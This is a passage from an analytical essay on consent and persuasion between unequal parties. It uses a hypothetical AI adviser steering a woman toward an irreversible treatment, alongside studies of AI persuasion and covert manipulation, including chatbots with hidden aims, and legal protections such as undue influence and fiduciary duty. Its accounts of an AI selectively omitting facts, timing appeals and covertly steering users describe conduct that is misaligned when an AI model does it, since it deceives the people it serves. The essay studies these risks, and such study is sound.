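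Real attempts would not be independent. If they are all variations on one argument, a mind that sees through the argument will reject nearly all of them, and three million attempts will achieve much less than the formula implies. But an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed much sooner. If no possible input would get a yes, p is zero and replaying the mind achieves nothing, but it is hard to be confident that any mind is like that. Christiano points out that the attacker needs only one situation in which the mind lets its guard down, and can go further from there. The mind may also have revealed something useful in a conversation it no longer remembers.

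The successful conversation might look ordinary to an outsider who saw none of the millions of refusals. A record of consent from a digital mind therefore means little unless we know how many times someone asked. The same is true to a lesser extent of Edith's consent, since the adviser may have tried many versions of the conversation on its model of her before speaking to her.

Bostrom and Shulman add that an attacker who experiments on one copy of a mind can use what it finds against every other copy. The attacker would then need the 57 years of conversation only once, however many victims there were. They also note that a population of copies would provide a lot of data for predicting how its members behave. Copies would presumably become less alike as their experiences differed, so a precisely tuned message might stop working, but a general weakness, such as a fear of being alone, would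 probably last longer.

Christiano's post mostly describes a cryptographic design that would prevent unauthorised copying and rewinding of a mind. Even a perfect version would not stop an attacker from training an imitation of the mind on its past conversations, much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained models on people's choices. But the imitation would be imperfect, so the victim would still be better off than if the attacker had an exact copy.

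### An honest speaker and a rational listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that these methods can work even when the listener makes no mistakes and the speaker is unwilling to mislead. In its example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

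The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must report the full result truthfully. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. She would convict 30% of them if an investigation revealed the whole truth.

The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is deliberately imperfect. Suppose it has two possible results, "looks guilty" and "looks innocent". He designs it so that every guilty defendant looks guilty, and so does some fraction x of the innocent ones. Out of all defendants, 0.3 are guilty and look it, and 0.7x are innocent but look guilty. When the judge hears "looks guilty", the probability that the defendant really is guilty is

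0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

She convicts if this is at least one half, so 0.7x can be at most 0.3, and x can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor wants x to be as large as possible, so he chooses 3/7. The judge then convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

For every hundred defendants, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Investigation | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
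|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Chosen by the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge gets 70 verdicts right with the prosecutor's investigation and would have got 70 right without it. She does learn from it, since everyone she acquits is certainly innocent, but the prosecutor has designed it so that all the benefit goes to him. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The prosecutor intends this, because if she were more confident than she needed to be, he could have made a few more innocent people look guilty without losing any convictions.

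The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief in guilt. She ends up certain of innocence in 40% of cases and thinking guilt 50% likely in the other 60%, so the average is still 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. He gains because he can choose how her beliefs are spread around that average, and because a verdict is all or nothing. If she instead imposed a fine proportional to the probability of guilt, and he cared only about the total in fines, no choice of investigation would help him. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that the speaker has nothing to gain when the listener already does what the speaker wants, as this judge would if most defendants were guilty.

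Edith either has the treatment for life or doesn't have it, so the adviser only needs to get her just past the point where accepting it seems better than refusing. The adviser would have less to gain from arranging the evidence if she could take the treatment in small steps and stop whenever she liked.

The prosecutor's scheme also depends on an accurate model of the judge, because it leaves no margin for error. In an example from *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal 2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants, but not how many are guilty. If earlier prosecutors all used the optimal scheme, half of those convicted were innocent, so only 20% of defendants are guilty. If she instead assumes that 40% are guilty, she will design an investigation that makes two-thirds of innocent defendants look guilty. If the true figure is 20%, only 27% of the defendants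 who look guilty are guilty, and the judge, who knows the true figure, acquits everyone.

Misjudging the judge's values can hurt the prosecutor just as much. Robertson finds that he can still gain when the judge is extremely averse to the losses from a wrong verdict, as long as he doesn't underestimate her aversion. A prosecutor who wasn't sure how strict the judge was could aim to make her 60% certain of guilt instead of 50%. He would then convict half of all defendants instead of 60%, but he would have some protection if he were wrong about her.

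In *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post about persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli expects that listing all the relevant states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. That makes it hard to calculate an optimal scheme for a case like Edith's, but the adviser only needs a better scheme than it would have found by chance.

### Leaving out true things

The prosecutor has to report whatever he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he would do no better if he could withhold results, as long as the judge knows which tests he ran and can verify what he does tell her. If she knows about a blood test and he doesn't report its result, she can assume that it favoured the defendant, so withholding the result helps him only if she doesn't know about the test.

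Edith is usually in that position. Suppose the adviser knows of twenty people who had the treatment, of whom twelve are glad and eight are sorry. It tells her truthfully about five of the glad ones. If she thinks they were picked at random, she will be very impressed, because five people picked at random from the twenty would all be glad only 5% of the time. If she knows that the adviser picked them because they were glad, she has learned only that at least five people are glad they had the treatment. She hears the same facts in both cases, but in the first she is mistaken about how the adviser chose them.

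Philosophers disagree about whether such silence is wrong when the speaker believes the conclusion. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development that he would probably, and in her view mistakenly, count against her position. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. The speaker tries to persuade someone of a view she sincerely believes and thinks justified, but deliberately omits a true point because it might lead the listener to the wrong conclusion, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

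That last condition is why a salesperson or courtroom lawyer can leave out a great deal without manipulating anyone in this sense. People expect them to present one side and can look elsewhere for the other. But Bob thinks Anna is giving him the whole picture, and that belief makes her case more persuasive. Her method would stop working if she told him about it, so Breakey concludes that he can't have consented to it.

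Nobody has time to mention everything, and Breakey does not object to putting the strongest points first. But lack of time becomes a weaker excuse the longer a conversation goes on. An adviser that has talked with Edith for years has had plenty of time to mention the eight people who were sorry. It could defend itself only by showing that she had always understood it was selling something.

### Choosing the options

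The adviser can also decide which options to offer Edith. Suppose she would prefer to try a six-month version of the treatment before committing for life. If she doesn't know it exists, the adviser can ask her to choose between the permanent treatment and her present temper, and describe both accurately. In terms of the earlier formula, the adviser is now searching over sets of options as well as messages.

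A manipulator can work by adding options as well as by removing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Harmful Options* that extra options can hurt people even when nobody takes them, though they shouldn't be able to hurt a perfectly rational agent, who can always ignore the bad ones. For example, a computer game is less fun if a corridor that skips all the fighting is always visible in the corner of the screen. Yudkowsky also imagines a devil who makes someone's life miserable solely by offering wishes that the person always turns down.

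Some of Yudkowsky's evidence is weaker. For example, he suggests that people enjoy a dessert less when they choose it from a menu of fourteen, because they feel the loss of the other thirteen. One reader pointed to research that found no significant effect of this kind. Another noted that an extra option can harm even a perfectly rational agent if the agent thinks the option is better than it is. This is the more serious danger for Edith, because the adviser knows much more than she does about what life is like after the treatment.

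Yudkowsky then considers a being that sees humans as flawed algorithms and doesn't have to guess what they will choose. He asks whether it is kind for such a being to offer them "choices that will assuredly be made wrongly". In a reply to a reader, he adds that adults are very rarely justified in taking choices away from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, though parents may do it for their children. Edith's adviser has the babysitter's problem, since it would largely settle the matter whether it offered the treatment or kept quiet about it.

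Less drastic changes to a set of options, such as highlighting one or making it the default, can also affect which one is chosen. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, such changes affect AI models much more than people. In the experiment it describes, players pay to uncover hidden prizes before choosing a basket, so accepting a suggestion saves them the cost of looking.

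### Where the power runs out

This is much harder when someone else is speaking too. The prosecutor gets a 60% conviction rate only because nobody else can investigate. If a defence lawyer could order a further test that settled each case, the thirty innocent people would go free and the conviction rate would fall to 30%. But a rival helps only if it can learn roughly as much as the first speaker and wants something different. A second adviser that also profits from the treatment would not help Edith, and a worried sister might lose the argument.

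A speaker also can't adapt to what it can't observe. The adviser that couldn't tell tired people from worried ones got 45%, however clever it was. But keeping one's mind private may be difficult, because behaviour reveals so much. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that could accurately model someone's inner thoughts from their ordinary public behaviour, and suggest that it might violate their privacy merely by thinking. Privacy may also not be enough, since the adversary that controlled the rare symbols caused extra errors without observing anything about the individual.

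Some mental states may be unpredictable even to someone who can observe them, because tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather. Such unpredictability would protect Edith better against plans made far in advance than against an adviser that watches her and waits for the right moment. If her moods are chaotic, the adviser can't know today how she will feel on a particular evening next spring, but it can wait until she has shouted at her son and raise the subject then.

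Improving an adviser's model of a person also brings diminishing returns. An adviser that already knows which people are tired and which are worried gains nothing from studying their childhoods, unless that suggests a new description to try. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) hints at this. A manipulative chatbot moved people towards a harmful financial option in 61.4% of cases, and one that also had explicit psychological strategies did so in 59.6%, compared with 28.3% for a neutral chatbot. This is weak evidence about much more capable advisers, because giving a chatbot a list of strategies differs from giving it a better model of the person.

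The most complete defence is to make the answer independent of the message. If P(yes | m, model) is the same for every m, searching for a better message cannot raise the chance of a yes. Edith could achieve this by resolving never to accept a permanent treatment from the adviser, but she would then also be ignoring anything true and important it had to tell her. The judge, by contrast, would get just as many verdicts right if she ignored this prosecutor.

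The judge could do better still by committing herself to a stricter standard. Suppose she announces that she will convict only when guilt is at least 95% likely, and the prosecutor believes her. The best he can do with an investigation that meets her standard is to convict about 32% of defendants. Fewer than 2% of all defendants are wrongly convicted, and she gets more than 98% of her verdicts right, up from 70%, because he can no longer benefit from keeping her in doubt. The rule is hard to stick to, though. If he ignored it and brought her a defendant who was 80% likely to be guilty, convicting would seem the better choice to her at that moment. Edith would face the same problem with a rule of this kind. She would have to adopt it before the adviser started trying to influence her, and keep to it on the evening when breaking it seemed most sensible.

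## What experiments show about persuasive power

Nobody has measured how much influence an adviser as capable as Edith's would have. The nearest evidence comes from conversations with AI systems, because researchers can vary a system's size, its writing speed and the information it has about the other person, then measure how much people's opinions change. In most of these trials, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader and rate it again. A control group talks about something unrelated or has no persuasive conversation. The effect, in points, is the difference between the groups' average final ratings.

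### AI against skilled humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, using 6,923 listeners who were not told whether they were talking to a person. On ten British policy questions, the AI moved listeners 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the questions themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved listeners by 8.3 points, so the AI's 4.6-point lead was more than half the size of their effect.

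The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, though a typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 such conversations. In a final experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

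Most of this advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. This improved their results by only one point, which could be chance. But when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Among both humans and AI, persuaders who made more of these claims changed people's views more.

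Kumar listed speed as a form of power, and it mattered a great deal in this experiment. The result is much weaker evidence that the AI understood its listeners better than the debaters did. It doesn't rule that out, though, because the slowed-down AI was still following a strategy of supplying lots of information, which works poorly in short messages.

Listeners were also bad at noticing when a persuader was wrong. Whether they thought the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Edith would probably do no better at judging claims about a treatment she has never had.

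### Size, training and facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes one AI more persuasive than another by testing 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training mattered more, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o thought to be equal in size differed by 3.5 points.

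The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told to rely on facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that persuasion researchers recommend, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

One part of the study closely resembles the search for the best message, m*, in the last section. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for freely available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter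 much. Better prediction of listeners therefore increased influence, but only slightly when the persuader chose among a dozen or so drafts of the same reply.

The most persuasive methods also tended to produce more errors. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

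### Whether it helps to know the person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The information did not detectably help human debaters.

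The researchers acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2026) that their original conclusion, that personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive, rested on a calculation error. The odds of persuasion were 49% higher with the information than without it, but the margin of error runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The trial still indicates that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters, though it doesn't establish that the information was the reason.

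*The Levers of Political Persuasion* gives a far more precise estimate. Its models received the listener's initial rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and political party. This information added 0.43 points on average, and less than one point in every version. After the correction, the two studies no longer contradict each other, because the wide range in the debate study includes small benefits as well as large ones.

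Other work does find a clear benefit from personalization. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT could write effective messages for people with particular personality traits or political leanings, in marketing, politics and health. The results may differ because of how much the persuader gets to say. GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage of its debates, whereas the models in the larger study could write at length. A persuader with room for many arguments has less need to know which one will work on a given person. In the last section's example, an adviser could describe the treatment both as a rest and as a way of protecting the family, with less need to know who was tired and who was worried.

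A model may also not need a profile of the person it is talking to, because people who argue back reveal what they care about. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, although it also had more time and space to make its case. A trial to test these explanations would have to vary both the length of the exchange and the personal information the model receives.

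*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) distinguishes personalising an AI's manner from personalising the content of its advice. It cites earlier work by Ruijten in which matching an AI's style to the user's personality made people rate the AI more highly but did not make it more persuasive.

All these profiles contain far less than Edith's adviser knows. Her age, job and politics would not reveal that she weeps at requiems and feels better for it. The trials show that a few facts about a stranger make a short political argument little more persuasive, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of observation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes slightly closer to Edith's situation. In that study, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. For some people, the AI remembered the earlier conversations or had a profile from a survey,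 and for the rest it had neither. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. Even an adviser with a poor memory may therefore gain some trust through daily contact alone.

### Persuaders with hidden aims

Political argument is a limited test of manipulation, because a persuader can be open about its aim and still succeed. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, by Sabour and colleagues, reports a trial of chatbots with hidden aims. Its 233 participants faced imaginary decisions about either money or emotional difficulties. In the emotional cases, people switched to a harmful option 42% of the time with a manipulative chatbot and 13% with a neutral one. In the financial cases, there were large shifts towards harmful options, yet 87% of people found the manipulative chatbot helpful, and only 13%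 mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

These gaps exist partly because people who used the manipulative chatbot missed out on good advice. The neutral chatbot was designed to help, and people who used it for financial decisions switched to the best option 32% of the time, compared with 5% for those who used the manipulative one. The choices were also hypothetical, so people had little reason to resist manipulation.

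*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read a one-sided set of cards. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of steering them towards one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency.

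In the policy conversations, 30% of the model's replies contained such tactics when it had instructions to use them and 9% when it had only the goal. The extra tactics changed more minds about supplements and strengthened some beliefs about investments, but made no detectable difference to the policy results. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change, perhaps because people found them off-putting, or because the model used them when it was already failing to persuade.

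So crude tactics seem to add little. Sabour and colleagues found the same with their list of psychological strategies. This is only partly reassuring about Edith's adviser, which uses none of the tactics the Google researchers counted. Its conversation with her would probably score as non-manipulative on their measure.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Paid participants in a persuasion experiment have to sit through the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot to see what happens when people use one for their own purposes. After 3,160 American voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers divided them into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot argued for eight weeks against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone)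 whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The second group used an unaltered chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The third group used only the unaltered chatbot.

The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the 0.034 from the eight weeks of covert persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open method shifted opinion by about 21 percentage points and the covert method by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

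The covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt such conversations, the subject never came up for 40% of the group. When it did, the chatbot typically said 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who were likely to give it more opportunities were no more persuaded. Users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

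The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, when it was freshest. But even among people who had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them covertly within the previous day, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the open one.

This is good evidence that it is hard to steer people by slipping an argument into conversations about something else. It is less reassuring in Edith's case, because her adviser can raise the treatment openly and talk about it all evening.

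### Whether some people are much easier to move

Average effects can hide large differences between people. If an AI moved opinion by 13 points on average, it may have moved everyone by 13 points, or moved a quarter of them by 52 points and the rest not at all. A trial that measures each person once, with one persuader, can't easily distinguish these cases because it can only compare groups.

Those comparisons have found modest and rather inconsistent differences. In the contests with human experts, the AI had a significant lead in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Its lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices, but the study examined many traits in a small sample. In the eight-week trial,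 the covert effect was nearly three times as large among people who trusted the chatbot, but that difference could be due to chance.

The clearest differences are between countries. The Google researchers found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons of results in India with those in Britain and the United States. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health questions, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. Trials of British and American volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how people elsewhere respond.

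A manipulator could approach many people and keep talking to the ones who respond, without needing a group that researchers can describe in advance. The average effect would then understate its influence over the people who respond. These findings don't, however, identify a group that will agree to almost anything.

### The argument about a ceiling

A far more capable persuader may not be far more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite influential theories of communication that put hard psychological limits on how far people can be moved. Their own results partly fit this. Persuasion rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so moving the average person another ten points would take a model trained with roughly two million times as much. Human persuaders also seem to differ little from one another in persuasiveness. In the contests with experts, none of the 318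 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average, and the debaters hardly improved with coaching.

The speed advantage that let the AI beat the debaters can't keep growing in the same way either, because people can only read so fast. Six AI replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, which take an ordinary reader about seven minutes, and the conversations typically lasted fourteen minutes. An AI that wrote ten times as much would lose its reader.

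The ceiling on persuasion may not be low, because the researchers tested only a small part of what a persuader could do. They estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information would move people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in their average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, they estimated that the combination would produce a shift of 26.5 points. They chose among drafts that followed a single strategy, so a wider search would probably do better. World-class debaters might have seemed to be the limit before an AI outperformed them in a test.

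The trials also leave out most of what makes Edith's adviser powerful. A participant arrives at a set time, discusses a set question with a stranger and leaves after a quarter of an hour. The persuader can't wait until the participant is having a bad evening, remove an option or spend a year earning trust. When Dezfouli and colleagues let a program control the rewards people received, it influenced their choices without using any arguments.

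There is probably a fairly low limit to how much a single text conversation can change the average person's political opinions. It would be a mistake to apply that limit to a party that controls the setting and has years to work, because nobody has measured anything similar. Nor has anyone shown that such a party could get people to agree to anything it liked. The trend with computing power doesn't settle the question, because it only describes how larger versions of similar systems perform at the same narrow task.

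A small effect can also change a decision. In the eight-week trial, the open conversation moved people by only half a point on a five-point scale, but this changed the answers of about a fifth of them to the yes-or-no question. Many of those who changed their answer must already have been close to switching. Edith is too, since she would accept the treatment on some days and refuse it on others.

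### From an opinion to a yes

All of this evidence concerns political views, small sums of money and imaginary choices. Consent is an act, and the methods that change people's opinions may not get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it raised signing was close to zero. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised signing. The most effective way to get a signature was a mixture of all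 the methods, including asking for small commitments first and helping people plan what to do.

The effect on opinions was mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among people who did. So an adviser seeking consent may not need to change someone's beliefs. If Edith already half wants to be calmer, the adviser could just work on getting her to book the appointment.

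These numbers may not carry over to a permanent treatment. Signing a petition takes a minute and has almost no consequences for the signer, while most people would hesitate before changing their temperament for life, and many would ask a friend. High stakes might make people much harder to persuade, but they might also make people rely more on whoever seems to know most. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people in an invented scenario they knew nothing about, suggested that people were more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant did not tailor its advice to them. Testing the question directly would mean persuading people to accept something irreversible, which would be unethical.

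When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision about donating was undetectable after four and a half months. People who had changed their minds about a policy could change them back, but Edith's agreement would have to last only until the treatment, which is irreversible.

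## How existing rules limit dealings between unequal parties

Judges and professional bodies have long had to decide whether to accept consent given to a much more powerful party, without a measure of that party's influence. Most of their rules rely on facts an outsider can check, rather than on what happened in a particular conversation. These facts include the parties' ages, their jobs, how long they have known each other and what the weaker party gave up.

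### Shifting the burden of proof

English courts will undo a transaction if one person got another to agree to it by misusing influence over them. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which dealt with eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. In seven of them, a bank was trying to enforce the security and the wife said her husband had unduly influenced her. Judges in such cases ask "how the intention was produced", a phrase from 1807, so a wife may escape the agreement even if she fully intended to sign it.

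A person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. The burden shifts if she shows both that she trusted the other party with her affairs, or that he had gained ascendancy over her, and that ordinary motives don't readily explain the transaction. He then has to produce evidence that she decided freely. In an 1881 case, an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge money from a family settlement to cover his mortgage debts. There was no direct evidence that he had pressured them, but he never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

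In some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, judges take it as given that one party had influence over the other. But they presume the influence was undue only if the weaker party can point to a transaction that needs explaining. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The more the weaker party stands to lose, the better the explanation has to be.

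A rule like this would help Edith. She has confided in her adviser for years, and ordinary motives don't readily explain permanently giving up grief. She could never prove that the adviser chose that evening deliberately, but under this rule she wouldn't have to, because the adviser would have to show that she had chosen freely.

The stronger party's most obvious defence is that the weaker one took independent advice. Nicholls thought such advice was useful evidence but not conclusive, because someone can fully understand a large gift and still make it under another person's influence. Lawyers for the wives called the existing system of legal advice a charade, but the judges refused to make banks or solicitors investigate each marriage. They reasoned that many wives would be outraged by the questions, solicitors could rarely find out the truth, and the couple would have to pay for the investigation.

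Under a procedure set by the House of Lords, whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the practical implications, usually by getting confirmation from a solicitor acting for her. The judges admitted that some husbands would still get away with undue influence, and that only a ban on such guarantees could prevent this. But a ban would also stop couples from using their most valuable asset to finance a business. Hill (2025) reports in *Undue Influence* that in June 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, extended the procedure to loans that a couple take out jointly, if more than a trivial part of the money goes to pay off one partner's debts.

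These remedies work by undoing the transaction later, so someone has to complain and there has to be something to give back. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman gave nearly all her property to the head of a religious sisterhood whose rules discouraged members from seeking outside advice. She left but waited about six years to sue. The judges thought she would have had a good claim to what remained of the money if she had acted sooner. Edith's position would be worse, because no court could give her back her old temperament and she would be too contented to ask for it.

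### Bans that consent can't lift

The American Psychological Association forbids psychologists to have sex with current therapy clients, however willing the client is, and with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends. After that, such a relationship is acceptable only in the most unusual circumstances, and the psychologist must show that it isn't exploitative. The relevant factors include how intense the therapy was, how it ended, the client's current mental state, and whether the therapist hinted during treatment that a relationship might be possible later. The last factor is meant to address therapists who use the sessions to prepare for a relationship after the two years.

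A therapist learns what frightens and comforts a client, while the client learns very little about the therapist. The client's love may be sincere, but neither can easily tell how much of it the therapy produced. With a flat ban on romantic relationships between them, nobody has to find out. The ban also doesn't assume that every such client's consent is invalid, which fits Rees and Ichikawa's view that predatory relationships can be wrong even when they are consensual.

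Nobody seems to know how long a therapist's influence over a client lasts, and rules on relationships with former clients set different time limits. Washington State bars psychologists from such relationships for five years, and longer in some circumstances (*WAC 246-924-358*). The American Psychiatric Association adopted a ban with no time limit in 1993, according to *Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination*. The article also warns that courts create confusion when they misuse scientific concepts in these disputes. A December 2024 draft of the American Psychological Association's revised code kept the existing two-year period, and the code was still under revision in August 2026, when the association's task force presented the current draft at a session listed in *Ethics Committee Presents*.

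These bans also depend on job titles. A life coach may know as much about a client as a psychologist does, yet belong to no professional body that could expel the coach. Edith's adviser has had years of intimate conversations with her, but if nobody calls those conversations therapy, the ban doesn't apply.

### Rules that depend on the size of the gap

Age-of-consent laws usually protect everyone below a certain age, but some also depend on the age gap between the two people. In Canada, the age of consent is 16, but a 14- or 15-year-old can consent to sex with someone less than five years older, and a 12- or 13-year-old with someone less than two years older. The age of consent rises to 18, without these exceptions, if the older person is in a position of trust or authority, if the younger person depends on them, or if the relationship is exploitative.

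Under Canadian law, a 15-year-old girl can consent to sex with an 18-year-old but not with a 30-year-old. She understands sex equally well in both cases, but the 30-year-old has far more experience of getting people to do things, and she is less likely to notice it happening. The law therefore treats her ability to consent as depending partly on the other person. Of the existing rules, this one comes closest to dealing with a capability gap directly.

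Age is a crude measure of that gap. A partner four years and eleven months older may be much more manipulative than one who is six years older, and a naive 25-year-old gets no protection. German law is more flexible in some cases. The general age of consent there is 14, but a person over 21 commits an offence by exploiting an under-16's inability to make free sexual decisions about the older person. This rule describes the wrong more accurately, but prosecutors must prove both the inability and the exploitation in each case.

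A close-in-age rule would be hard to adapt to Edith and her adviser. Such a rule relies on ages, which are easy to check, but age is irrelevant if the adviser is a machine, and there is no agreed measure of how much better one mind is than another at predicting people.

### Duties of loyalty

Some people need a stronger party to have power over their affairs, as when a child inherits property and needs an adult to manage it. The law lets trustees, solicitors and company directors hold such power but makes them fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests before their own. A fiduciary must not profit from the position or take on a conflicting interest without proper authority, such as the informed consent of the person they serve.

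Judges strictly enforce the rule against fiduciaries making unauthorised profits from their position. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child couldn't have obtained it, because trustees who could keep such leases might not try hard to renew them for their beneficiaries. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), a solicitor acted honestly and made a lot of money for a family trust, but he had to give up his own profit, though the court allowed him payment for his work. Neither court had to decide whether self-interest had affected the fiduciary's judgment.

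DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, include duties of loyalty among the possible protections for people who form attachments to robots and chatbots. They cite Judith Donath's question about whom a robot dog fetches for. Sony sold its first robot dogs in the 1990s as toys for their owners to enjoy. A later version cost $2,900 plus $300 a year for a subscription that let the dog "grow", which gave Sony a reason to keep owners attached. They also describe an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner that looks sad until its owner buys a software upgrade. A company with a duty of loyalty could still sell the upgrade, but it couldn't use the owner's pity against the owner's interests.

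Loyalty removes a motive for manipulation but, as with Kumar's babysitter, not the power to manipulate. Edith's adviser might sincerely believe that she would be better off placid and choose its evening for that reason. The exception for informed consent is also a problem when the gap in capability is large, because a fiduciary who is very good at getting agreement could use that skill to escape the duty.

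### Leaving people alone

The most restrictive rule forbids nearly all contact. For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials went looking for isolated indigenous groups in the Amazon and left out metal tools and pots to draw them in. In 1987 FUNAI, the government's agency for indigenous peoples, reversed this policy. Its staff now try to locate isolated groups, keep outsiders off their land and monitor the groups from a distance. They make contact only in exceptional cases, such as when a group is in serious danger.

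The main reason for this policy is disease. Isolated people have little immunity to influenza or measles, and epidemics after contact have often killed a large part of a group, sometimes more than half. Another reason is violence, since loggers, miners and drug traffickers have attacked people in their way. Both reasons concern harm, and both would be weaker if police admitted only vaccinated doctors who had quarantined for weeks.

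The problem of consent would remain. Officials can't ask a group whether it wants contact without making contact, and by then part of the decision has been made. An early yes would also mean little. The old practice of leaving gifts was effective at getting agreement from people who had no idea what they were agreeing to. Someone who picks up a steel axe has agreed to have an axe, and can't know that his grandchildren may depend on the people who make axes.

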